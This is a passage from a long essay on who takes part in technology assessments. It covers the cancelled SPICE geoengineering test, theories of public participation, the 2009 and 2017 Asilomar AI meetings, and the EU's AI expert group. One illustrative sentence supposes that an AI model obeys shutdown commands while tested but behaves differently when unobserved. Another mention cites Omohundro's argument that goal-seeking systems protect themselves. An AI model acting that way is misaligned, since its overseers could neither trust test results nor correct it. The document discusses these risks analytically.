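The partners cancelled the balloon test in May 2012, before any flight had taken place. Watson gave three reasons in a personal statement, which a reader copied into an online discussion begun by Carana (2012), *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*. First, there were no international rules for such experiments, and even a harmless demonstration felt "somewhat premature" to him, though he said many of his colleagues disagreed. Second, there was a patent application for the delivery technology. Third, discussing both matters properly would take time, and the results, which were meant to improve the project's computer models, would be less useful the later they came, so another postponement would in effect have been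 a cancellation.

Pidgeon and colleagues name the patent as the main reason. Peter Davidson, a consultant, and Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the SPICE team, had applied for it before anyone proposed the project. Davidson had also been a mentor at the sandpit. He told Cressey that he had stayed out of discussions of SPICE and that EPSRC knew he might have intellectual property. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* also states that the funders knew of the potential conflict before they awarded the grant. The rest of the team learned the details a year into the project. Another mentor, Tim Kruger, was unhappy that nobody had told him about the application. Cressey found no suggestion of improper conduct, and Hunt said any income would go to climate charities.

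Stephen Salter, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, thought cancelling made no sense. In the same online discussion, he pointed out that a patent lets its owner stop others from profiting but does not stop research, and that the team could have learned a lot by pumping water up the hose without releasing any. He may well have been right about both, but Watson was worried about the conflict of interest.

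The citizens in the workshops were prepared to let the experiment go ahead, so including the public did not stop it. It was stopped mostly over ownership, which none of the review's five criteria covered, even though Pidgeon and colleagues list "Who owns it?" among the standard questions for early public discussion of a technology. The workshop participants came closer to the issue when they raised commercial interests, although they said little about patents. The delay may even have helped the team. If the balloon had flown in October 2011, the patent would probably have come to light afterwards, when campaigners could have made much more of it.

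Favourable assessments of the process deserve somewhat less weight because they come mostly from insiders. Owen and Macnaghten ran it, Stilgoe worked with the SPICE team, and the claim that the workshops were a successful model comes from the people who held them. Their account may still be right, but SPICE is a single case.

### Reasons for including people

In *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990), the political scientist Daniel Fiorino gave three reasons for public participation that scholars still use. The substantive reason is that it improves decisions, because lay people notice things experts miss and can judge risks as soundly. The normative reason is that people in a democracy have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. The instrumental reason is that participation makes a decision easier to trust and accept. These reasons correspond fairly well to credibility,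 procedural legitimacy and perceived legitimacy, respectively.

*Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) describes how evaluators judge public participation by whether it brought more information into a decision, made the decision more democratic, and made people more willing to accept it. SPICE does reasonably well on information, since the panel used the workshops to shape its requests to the team. Its democratic gain was small, because thirty-two British residents cannot speak for the rest of the world, which shares the same stratosphere. Nobody measured acceptance, and the campaigners attacked the project despite the workshops.

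An organiser who cares only about acceptance has no reason to listen to inconvenient views, and will regard a jury that says no as a failure. The democratic reason for inclusion faces a different challenge, since nobody elected the jury. Rippe and Schaber (1999), in *Democracy and Environmental Decision-Making*, argue that citizen panels should only ever advise, and then only in exceptional local cases. Limiting panels to advice is compatible with RRI, and the SPICE workshops respected that limit. Limiting them to local cases would rule them out for any technology with global effects, where elected governments also have trouble representing everyone concerned.

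Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, considers the output of an assessment as well as who takes part. In his terms, an assessment closes a question down when it delivers a single recommendation. It opens the question up when it sets out several defensible answers and the assumptions behind each, so that decision-makers can see what they are choosing. Participation does not guarantee either result. A citizens' jury that must answer yes or no closes a question down, while a committee of specialists can open one up by publishing its disagreements.

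In SPICE, the workshop participants wanted to know why anyone was pursuing stratospheric particles at all, while the panel had to decide whether one balloon flight could go ahead. Pidgeon and colleagues accept that when a sponsor sets the terms and recruits people who are new to the subject, the discussion may reproduce the sponsor's framing.

### How criticism makes conclusions more objective

Fiorino's substantive reason depends on outsiders being able to improve technical work. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, explained how they could in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. Suppose an AI model obeys a thousand shutdown commands during testing. To treat this as evidence that people can control the model, researchers must assume that it behaves the same way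 when nobody is testing it. Researchers often pick up such assumptions from their training or their values. If everyone in a field shares an assumption, nobody notices it because all their experiments take it for granted, but someone who does not share it can point it out.

For Longino, objectivity belongs to a community more than to a person, and it comes in degrees. It depends on four conditions. The community needs public places for criticism and standards of argument that both sides can appeal to. It must treat its members as intellectual equals, so that an argument does not win because of the speaker's rank, though in her later book she qualifies this to allow for differences in competence. Finally, it needs uptake, which means that it pays attention to criticism and its beliefs can change as a result.

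Uptake does not require a panel to accept a criticism, but a panel that lets a sceptic speak and then publishes its draft unaltered, without giving a reason, has not taken up her criticism. At Asilomar, Andrew Lewis's minority report on animal viruses led his working group to rewrite its proposal, but the conference never discussed the open letter from Science for the People.

Longino's argument is mainly conceptual, and it does not show that every added critic helps. A group can take up a bad criticism and end up further from the truth. The outcome depends largely on whether the group's shared standards are good enough to sort useful objections from useless ones.

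### Objections to wider inclusion

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked where participation should stop. Their colleagues had shown that people without scientific credentials sometimes know better than scientists, but Collins and Evans complained that nobody had said how far this went. They proposed limiting participation to people with real expertise, whether or not it was certified. This could be contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, or interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the work competently with those who do it.

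The sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, are a favourite example in this literature. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, government scientists gave them poor advice about contaminated grazing, partly because the scientists ignored what the farmers knew about their land and flocks. Collins and Evans regard the farmers as experts without formal qualifications. On this view, the case supports consulting people with relevant experience, but not members of the public who lack it.

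Brian Wynne, who had studied the farmers, and Sheila Jasanoff both replied in 2003 that this position takes the question for granted, when much of the public's disagreement with experts is about which question to ask. The two positions are more compatible than they appear in this exchange. Whether a hose will hold in a high wind is a question for engineers, but they have no special authority on whether Britain should research artificial cooling at all.

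The tobacco and fossil fuel industries present a harder problem, because they used the methods of scientific criticism against science. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product". Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how a few well-connected scientists helped cast doubt first on the harms of smoking and later on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. These scientists published, testified and demanded balance, and on the surface they looked just like the critics Longino wants. A panel would have had to include them under a rule that all dissent deserves a seat.

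Longino's conditions contain an answer, because uptake applies to critics as well. Someone who repeats an objection for twenty years without engaging with the replies is no longer taking part in the discussion. This is easier to detect than bad faith and safer to judge, since industry funding does not reliably show whether a critic is honest. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann warn in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that attempts to identify and exclude harmful dissent are unreliable and may silence valuable critics.

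Pidgeon and colleagues acknowledge another objection, that the results of public engagement routinely have "nowhere to go". They avoided this by doing their study for a particular decision, and the panel used the study. But their method left out the most vocal supporters and opponents, on the theory that participants should not yet have taken sides. The team was to consult these groups separately and later, so the campaigners' first real contribution was a letter to a minister.

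Inclusion also takes time, and SPICE lost its field test partly because the results were losing value during the discussions. It can also restrain the wrong people. Watson was frustrated that his team faced such scrutiny when Yuri Izrael had already run field trials without any governance. Defenders of RRI reply that inclusion is slow because it starts late. Von Schomberg quotes a Nokia manager who reckoned that correcting a service in operation typically costs a thousand times more than correcting it at the design stage. The figure is one manager's estimate, but the SPICE talks would plausibly have taken less time if they had started in 2010. An assessment of AI has less time to spare. If a panel spends two years consulting, it may end up reporting on models nobody uses any more, so it needs deadlines for objections and should publish provisional findings in the meantime.

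### Which critics a panel must hear

These arguments point to a test that looks at the objection before it looks at the person. "Hearing" a critic should mean that the panel publishes the objection in a form the critic accepts, together with a reasoned reply, and changes its conclusion if it has no good reply. The critic need not have a seat. A panel owes this to anyone whose objection meets four conditions:

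1. If it were correct, it would change one of the panel's conclusions or show that the panel's question leaves out something the decision depends on.
2. It comes with reasons that other people can check, or it names the evidence that would settle the matter.
3. The critic knows the relevant part of the problem, through training or experience.
4. It is new, or the critic has dealt with the answers already given.

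Critics should not fail the second condition because they lack data that an AI developer refuses to release. The third covers the Cumbrian farmers as well as professors, and a critic who objects to how an assessment is framed needs to understand the decision rather than the engineering. No condition excludes critics with financial interests, because that would rule out most of the people who have worked on the largest AI models. Critics should declare these interests, and readers can take them into account.

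Science for the People would have passed this test in 1975 because of its signatories' training and their point about public involvement. The letter against SPICE also passes. Lawyers could check its claim about the biodiversity convention, and its claim about climate negotiations concerned something the safety review did not cover. Salter, who thought the team too cautious, passes as well. The tobacco industry's scientists would have passed in the early 1950s, but failed once they kept repeating points that others had answered.

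The test is deliberately easy to pass the first time, because replying to a weak objection takes a page or two, whereas missing a good one may leave the whole conclusion wrong. The test's main weakness is that a panel's organisers will be tempted to fail inconvenient critics. They should at least publish the objections they rejected and their reasons, so that others can see any pattern.

People who will live with a risk can take part without passing any of these tests, because their claim rests on Fiorino's normative reason. It gives them a say in which questions the assessment covers and how much risk is acceptable, for example through a mini-public, a group of ordinary citizens who study an issue and deliberate on it. It does not oblige the panel to treat their views on a technical finding as evidence.

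### RRI in funding policy and in AI

RRI quickly gained influence in EU research policy and then lost it. Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020, applied it across all fields. The Commission translated it into headings such as public engagement, gender equality, open access, ethics and science education. Officials can audit these more easily than reflexivity, but a project could satisfy most of them without letting outsiders change anything. In 2020 Novitzky and colleagues reported in *Science* that Horizon 2020 had put RRI into practice only to a limited extent. Its successor, Horizon Europe, began in 2021 without the separate programme that had funded much of the work on RRI.

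The vagueness of responsible research and innovation probably helped make it easy to adopt, because it committed nobody to very much, and just as easy for a later administration to drop. An early paper, *Responsible research and innovation*, admitted that the idea might "intuitively feel right" while lacking clarity about its definition, practice and motivation.

The approach lasted better in Britain. EPSRC had already asked applicants in nanoscience to report the wider implications of their work, and in 2013 it adopted a version of the four dimensions under the headings anticipate, reflect, engage and act. "Engage" is a weaker word than "include", since a researcher can engage with people who have no power over the project. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, has since used the same language for AI. Its Responsible AI UK programme funded Public Voices in AI, which looked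 for ways to give the public more influence over AI research and policy and ended in 2025.

Like the SPICE panel, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in 2026 are outsiders who examine a project while it is still under way. In RRI's terms, they may improve anticipation, and also reflexivity if the companies listen to them. They add little inclusion, because the companies choose them from a small group of specialists and the public takes no part.

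Evaluators of AI models also lack the panel's main source of power. The research councils could keep the balloon on the ground because they were paying for the project, just as the National Institutes of Health could impose the Asilomar rules on laboratories it funded. Private investors and customers pay for the largest AI models, so an evaluator can publish a damning report on a training run but can't withhold its funding.

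## Two invitation-only AI meetings at Asilomar, 2009 and 2017

AI researchers have met at Asilomar twice to discuss where their field was heading. Neither meeting could control anyone's work through funding, so its influence depended on who took part and what they could claim to agree about. Nineteen researchers came in February 2009, and most doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. In January 2017, about 150 researchers, executives, philosophers and others approved a list of principles that included planning for catastrophes caused by AI. Eight members of the 2009 panel attended the 2017 conference.

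### A panel of AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the field's main scientific societies. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, to respond to concerns about losing control of it, and to judge whether researchers needed guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems.

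The mandate traced those concerns to two people with scientific training: the statistician I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction. Good had written about an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems design better AI systems. But the mandate also referred to the "myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", wording that is not quite neutral.

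AAAI lists 25 panelists, including the chairs. All worked in computer science or a related field such as medical informatics, except Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist with degrees in medical sciences, philosophy and psychology. The computer scientists covered most of AI at the time, from machine learning (Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng) and robotics (Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso) to logic, planning and the study of how several programs interact. The panel had no practising lawyer, economist or professional ethicist, although one of its three subgroups dealt with ethics and law.

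The panel also had no one known for arguing that an intelligence explosion was likely or dangerous, though such people were not hard to find. Vinge was alive and had taught at a university. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, had argued in a 2008 paper that capable goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. His argument easily meets the four conditions proposed earlier for critics a panel must hear, so the panel should have at least published a reply to him.

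David McAllester chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress and concerns about control. Milind Tambe's subgroup covered the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz's covered ethical and legal challenges. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of the 25 panelists met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. The six who did not attend included Toru Ishida and Sarit Kraus, the only two panelists who worked outside North America and Europe.

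Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, said they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place to reflect, and partly for its symbolism. They hoped to write something as crisp and digestible as the statement biologists produced there in 1975. Otherwise they thought the comparison was poor, because the biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium, whereas AI had progressed steadily, at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

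### Scepticism without a published rationale

Six panelists presented highlights at a one-hour public session in Pasadena that July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Horvitz and Selman published their interim report in August. It is only a few pages long, but for years people cited its treatment of loss of control as the mainstream view of AI researchers.

Horvitz and Selman attribute the worry to outsiders. They describe concerns "expressed by lay people" and popularised by science fiction, and a tendency among the public, novelists and futurists to dwell on radical outcomes. The only futurist they name is Ray Kurzweil, as an example of a utopian one. They mention that panelists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but they do not name Good and Vinge, whom the mandate had credited with the idea. A reader would not learn from their account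 that anyone with technical training took the worry seriously.

They then report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. They give no headcount, probability or date, so nobody can check the judgement against events. The phrase might mean that 24 panelists thought these outcomes impossible this century, or that 15 thought them unlikely before 2030.

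The subgroup recommended telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". But the panelists also agreed that research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better and distinguish its possible forms, because technical work would probably clarify its likelihood and risks.

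People can consistently think a danger improbable and still want to study it, as aircraft engineers often do. Reassuring the public about its likelihood is harder to justify when, by the panel's own account, researchers had yet to define that likelihood properly. The interim report does not supply the rationale either. At most, it remarks that progress had been disappointing, which is a reason to expect powerful AI later but not a reason to think people could control it once they had built it.

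The question of timing also disappeared. In July the conference programme listed a subgroup on the nature and timing of disruptive advances. A month later Horvitz and Selman instead described a subgroup on "shorter-term challenges", which had discussed privacy, collaboration between people and machines, and misuse. This part of the report has aged best. Panelists warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that could learn and reason, and called for defensive research before anyone had evidence of such attacks.

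McAllester did not fully agree with the conclusion of the subgroup he chaired. When someone wrote to ask whether the panel had made progress in sharing its rationale, he replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he thought it wrong to rule out an "AI chain reaction" within a few decades. He added that he was trying his hardest to bring one about. He allowed his correspondent to publish this.

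Horvitz was less definite. In a radio interview, he said the idea that his virtual receptionist might lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But when the interviewer asked if he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no. He said there had been a mix of views and that he had "mixed feelings" himself.

Neither remark contradicts the phrase "overall skepticism", which leaves room for exceptions. But the public learned of the exceptions only by chance, and one of them was the person who had led the work on this question. Readers would have learned more if the report had included his dissent.

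The interim report said that a final report would follow, but none seems to have appeared. AAAI's page on the study, still online in 2026, lists the chairs' interim report, the slides from the July briefing and a link to a newspaper article, but no detailed account of the panel's reasons for its comfort.

### From Puerto Rico back to Asilomar

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce extreme risks from technology, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Its scientific organising committee included both chairs of the 2009 panel, Horvitz and Selman, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The group photograph caption in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 79 people, five of them from the 2009 panel. Attendees included Elon Musk, Vinge, and two prominent writers on the dangers of superintelligence, the Oxford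 philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. One session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Selman gave one of the talks.

The institute admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. It kept the conference private until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Soon afterwards, the institute published an open letter on research priorities that, according to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reflected many of the attendees' views. A programme of research grants followed.

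The January 2017 conference, again at Asilomar, began with a two-day workshop for the 37 grant recipients, followed by a main event of two and a half days. Attendance figures vary. Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts 146 people, while IIIM, an Icelandic institute whose director attended, gives 150. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists 156 names and one unidentified face, but omits Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who gave a talk. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) gives "over 1000 participants", which cannot be right. Blue and Hogan may have confused attendance with the number of AI researchers who later signed the principles, which had reached 1,273 by the time of the annual report.

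The best guide to who came is the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), a booklet of 149 short biographies. It includes well-known academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, economists, lawyers, philosophers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Ten people came from DeepMind, seven from OpenAI (counting its co-founder Sam Altman and Paul Christiano, who was about to join) and five from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. Kurzweil, the utopian futurist of the 2009 report, was by then a director of engineering at Google and discussed superintelligence on the same panel as Selman.

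Yann LeCun of Facebook, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute and Ng attended the 2017 meeting, though all three were publicly sceptical about the danger. People more concerned with present-day harms also came, including Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who soon afterwards founded an institute on the social effects of AI. The American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch each had a senior representative there. The group was much broader than the 25 panelists of 2009, and broader than the biologists of 1975.

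Some groups were still missing. One afternoon session was about how automation could bring prosperity without leaving people short of income or purpose, and its speakers were academics and executives. The booklet lists no trade unionists, no serving elected politicians, and nobody working in Africa, India or Latin America. Ng was chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, but no one came from a Chinese university or ministry.

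Many participants also had financial ties to the hosts. Musk, Jaan Tallinn and the investor Alexander Tamas sponsored and attended the conference. Dozens of participants, including Selman, Veloso and Thomas Dietterich from the 2009 panel, had grants from the institute. The money may not have changed anyone's opinion, but people who apply for grants to make AI safe are more likely than their colleagues to think the problem worth solving.

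### Twenty-three principles and a 90 per cent rule

The Future of Life Institute drafted the first list of principles itself. According to the institute's account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), staff read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and condensed the views they found into a list. They then surveyed the people who were coming to the conference and revised the list substantially. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, improved some, added several and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

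This is a better procedure than 1975's show of hands on an entire text minutes before lunch. Participants could support one principle and reject another, and they had proposed changes before arriving. But the institute's account gives no totals for individual principles and does not list the ones that failed. An outsider can't tell whether a principle barely passed or passed unanimously, or how many participants answered the survey.

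Twenty-three principles made the final list: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values such as privacy and shared prosperity, and five on longer-term issues. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was proudest of the last group. He wrote in the institute's annual report that the 2015 letter had used only "vague terms", whereas these principles had "real teeth" because they explicitly mention self-improving AI, superintelligence and existential risk. Nobody can enforce the principles, however, and in the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) the organisers more modestly hoped that they would provide "aspirational goals".

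Ninety per cent sounds like a demanding standard. How demanding it really is depends on the guest list.

Suppose 30 per cent of a field opposes some principle, and 150 people attend a conference and vote according to the views they already held. If the attendees are representative, 45 of them are opponents, so support is 70 per cent and the principle fails. The principle can pass with at most 15 opponents, and if the organisers drew the 150 names at random from a large field, the chance of getting so few would be under one in a hundred million. But if opponents make up only 5 per cent of those present, which is seven or eight people, support rises to about 95 per cent and the principle passes without anyone changing their mind.

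A much smaller imbalance would do. If an opponent is *r* times as likely as a supporter to end up in the room, opponents make up 0.3*r* / (0.3*r* + 0.7) of those present:

| An opponent's chance of attending, compared with a supporter's | Opponents in the room | Support | Result under a 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30.0% | 70.0% | Fails |
| Half | 17.6% | 82.4% | Fails |
| A quarter | 9.7% | 90.3% | Passes |
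| An eighth | 5.1% | 94.9% | Passes |

If opponents are half as likely as others to be invited, and half as likely to accept an invitation, they will be a quarter as likely to attend, even if nobody rigs the selection. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a distraction probably knows fewer of the organisers and has less reason to give up several days to talk about it.

The example leaves out persuasion, which is one purpose of a conference. Some of the people who voted yes in 2017 may have arrived opposed and changed their minds after hearing a good argument. But readers can't tell from a vote taken only at the end how much of the agreement came from persuasion and how much from the selection of participants. The institute also surveyed people beforehand, so it could perhaps have published a comparison.

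A high threshold protects minorities among the attendees, since 16 opponents out of 150 can block any proposal. This pushes the organisers towards wording that is hard to reject. One of the principles is that, because experts disagree about how capable AI could become, people should avoid "strong assumptions" about the limits. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who attended and signed, told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed, because scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an imminent danger, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists.

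Weld's signature adds one to the total of 1,273, just as Yudkowsky's would. Readers also can't use the total to calculate what share of people agreed, because those who disagreed had nothing to sign.

### The argument over closed meetings

Blue and Hogan, who work on the politics of science and technology, argue that the conference repeated the faults that critics found in the 1975 meeting. They say the process promoted longtermism (the view that protecting people in the distant future is a central moral task today), restricted the public's part in policy, and strengthened industry's control over how society governs AI. They also find many of the principles vague. The one on personal data, for instance, covers data that people generate but not data that others collect about them.

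Their paper has errors besides the attendance figure. They attribute effective altruism to Bostrom and describe it as a belief in creating wealth for the public good, but its founders, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, used the term to mean using evidence to do as much good as possible. They also claim that much of the conference centred on topics including "ways to circumvent regulation". The published programme doesn't support this. Its session on law covered how legal systems and treaties could become fairer and keep pace with AI.

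Tegmark more or less admits to setting an agenda when he calls the conference a milestone in bringing the safety of highly general AI into the mainstream. That is objectionable only if the agenda was bad or hidden, and he did not hide it. The charge about the public is correct, because only invited people could change the text, and the institute opened the discussion on its website after the vote.

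Blue and Hogan could have used the attendance list to make a stronger argument about industry than the ones they make. DeepMind and OpenAI together supplied 17 people, or about 11 per cent of the biographies in the booklet. Because a principle needed 90 per cent support, those 17 could have blocked any principle by all voting against it. There is no sign that they voted together, but a principle that both companies strongly disliked, such as a binding limit on their research, could hardly have passed.

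The Future of Life Institute's later conduct does not look like that of an industry front. Its letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and cited the Asilomar principles in support. Blue and Hogan treat the letter as part of the same expert-led process, because it asked for time for laboratories and experts to write safety rules. Their reading fits less well with a 2025 statement, listed on the institute's *AI Principles* page, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in".

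The organisers defend closed meetings on two grounds. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* page states that meetings of experts from academia and industry can greatly improve common understanding. For the Puerto Rico meeting, the institute said more specifically that excluding the media would allow "candid and constructive discussions". It relaxed the rule somewhat in 2017. Participants had agreed to an informal non-disclosure agreement, which Conn calls a "FrieNDA". The institute posted videos and slides only with each speaker's approval, but it expected to post almost everything.

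Candour is a serious reason for holding closed meetings. Executives of rival companies will not discuss their doubts in front of reporters, and in 2015 a professor who talked about superintelligence risked looking foolish. McAllester was franker in a private letter than the panel was in public, which supports the organisers' case. But the need for candour justifies only confidentiality, not a particular choice of guests. A trade unionist or an official from Nairobi can keep a confidence as well as a software executive can, so the institute could have kept the discussions private and still chosen a third of its guests from outside its own circles.

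### What changed between 2009 and 2017

The two meetings are a convenient example for anyone arguing that guest lists determine conclusions. In 2009, AAAI invited AI researchers, who reached reassuring conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's 2017 meeting also included people who had worried about superintelligence for years, and it produced principles about existential risk.

The two texts are much closer than they sound, because the two groups answered different questions. The 2009 panel judged how likely an intelligence explosion was, while the 2017 conference agreed on how people should behave given that nobody knew how likely it was. A panelist who put the probability of losing control at 2 per cent could have endorsed both the 2009 scepticism and all 23 principles without contradicting herself. The panel also asked for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, which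 the institute's grants later funded.

Machine learning had also improved greatly in the eight years between the meetings. In 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players, about a decade earlier than many experts had expected. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014. Even a panel with the same members might well have written something different in 2017, because the slow progress that had reassured the 2009 panel had ended.

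People who attended both meetings ought to provide the best evidence of whether opinion changed, because a change in their views can't be due to a change in who attended. But neither organiser published individual votes. Horvitz and Selman first reported that the field was comfortable, then later organised conferences on its dangers. Selman, Dietterich and Veloso accepted grants for research on making AI systems safe. This suggests that they had come to think the subject more important, but they may not have thought the danger any greater, and Horvitz had mixed feelings to begin with. Ng said in 2015 that he worried about evil AI about as much as he worried about overpopulation on Mars, but he still attended the 2017 meeting.

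The guest list probably affected how the 2009 report described the people who disagreed. It is hard to imagine Horvitz and Selman attributing the worry to lay people and science fiction if Omohundro had attended and read the draft. Someone would also have asked for the missing rationale. This effect is modest and concerns the quality of the reasoning more than the verdict, but it can be inferred without assuming what the panel would have concluded.

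If the 2009 Asilomar panelists had voted on the sentence about "low likelihood" under the institute's later 90 per cent rule, two dissenters out of nineteen would have defeated it, and McAllester might have been one of them. Depending on the procedure, the same group with the same opinions could have published either a reassurance or nothing on the subject.

### AAAI surveys its community

In 2024 AAAI set up a new panel. Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president at the time, had helped organise the conferences in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar, and she invited 24 experienced AI researchers to join her. The panel worked mostly online from that summer until the following spring and met in person for one day. AAAI (2025) published the results in 17 chapters on topics from reasoning to geopolitics. Seven of the 25 members, including Horvitz and Selman, had served on the 2009 panel.

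The members were again almost all AI researchers, but this time their opinions on the dangers varied more. The panel included both Russell, who has argued for years that advanced AI could escape human control, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist well known for arguing that such predictions are overblown. Fifteen other people contributed to particular chapters, including Bengio, who helped with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. No panel member came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which were building the most capable systems.

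The panel also surveyed the AAAI community, which its predecessor had not done, and received 475 responses. About 20 per cent of respondents were students. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. North America accounted for 53 per cent, Asia for 20 per cent and Europe for 19 per cent.

The result that attracted most attention was that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Seventy per cent also opposed halting research on AGI until there was a way to control it fully. These answers don't necessarily show the same scepticism as in 2009, because the questions were about one route to AGI and one policy. Someone could doubt that larger language models would lead to AGI and still fear AGI built another way. The answers also predate the models of 2026, and the same people might answer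 differently now.

A survey's results also depend on who is invited to answer. AAAI has long been home to symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit rules and logic, and researchers in that tradition have technical and professional reasons to doubt that scaling neural networks will be enough. In the chapter on reasoning, 62 per cent of those who answered thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. Researchers at a company that trains large language models would probably have given a much lower figure. Surveys of people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences reach a different part of the field and have their own selection problems.

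Publishing the figures still helps, because readers can see where the panel and its own community disagree. Only 37 per cent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. The chapter's chairs, who work on methods that give such guarantees, suggested communicating the importance of those methods better. In 2009 AAAI's panelists had likewise proposed to educate people who did not share their view. This time, readers can see that most of the AI researchers who replied did not share the chairs' view.

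## The European Union's expert group on AI and its code of practice

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and gave them nine months to write ethics guidelines. Six years later it invited nearly a thousand participants to help with a code of practice for the most capable AI models, which, unlike the guidelines, was backed by a law. Both processes were far more open than any of the Asilomar meetings, but in both, some participants complained that others decided what the text would say.

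### Fifty-two members from 500 applicants

The Commission recruited the group through an open call. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making and had a seat in the group, reported that the Commission received 500 applications and picked 30 men and 22 women. The members came from 28 countries, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group for the Commission but published the article in her own name.

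Critics objected to the balance between sectors. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations brought the total to 26, half the group. They also counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, through an employee, the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

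The Commission replaced departing members from a reserve list, but the proportions from each sector hardly changed. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the internal market, told the European Parliament that the final 50 members included 23 from industry, 17 from academia, and 10 from civil society and public authorities (Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*). Smuha defends the large industry contingent by arguing that the guidelines were voluntary, so companies would have to apply them, and that company staff knew how AI systems worked in use.

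Counting employers probably understates the industry's connections. EUobserver reported that Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who became one of the Commission's most important advisers on AI, had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the digital rights group Access Now, which criticised industry dominance from inside the expert group, also took money from technology companies. This funding doesn't show that anyone changed their opinion to please a donor. But the Commission required members who applied in a personal capacity to be free of conflicts of interest. It then refused to release their declarations of independence because they contained personal data, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had applied its own rule.

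### From red lines to critical concerns

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the few ethicists in the group. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and proposed prohibiting, among other things, research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are.

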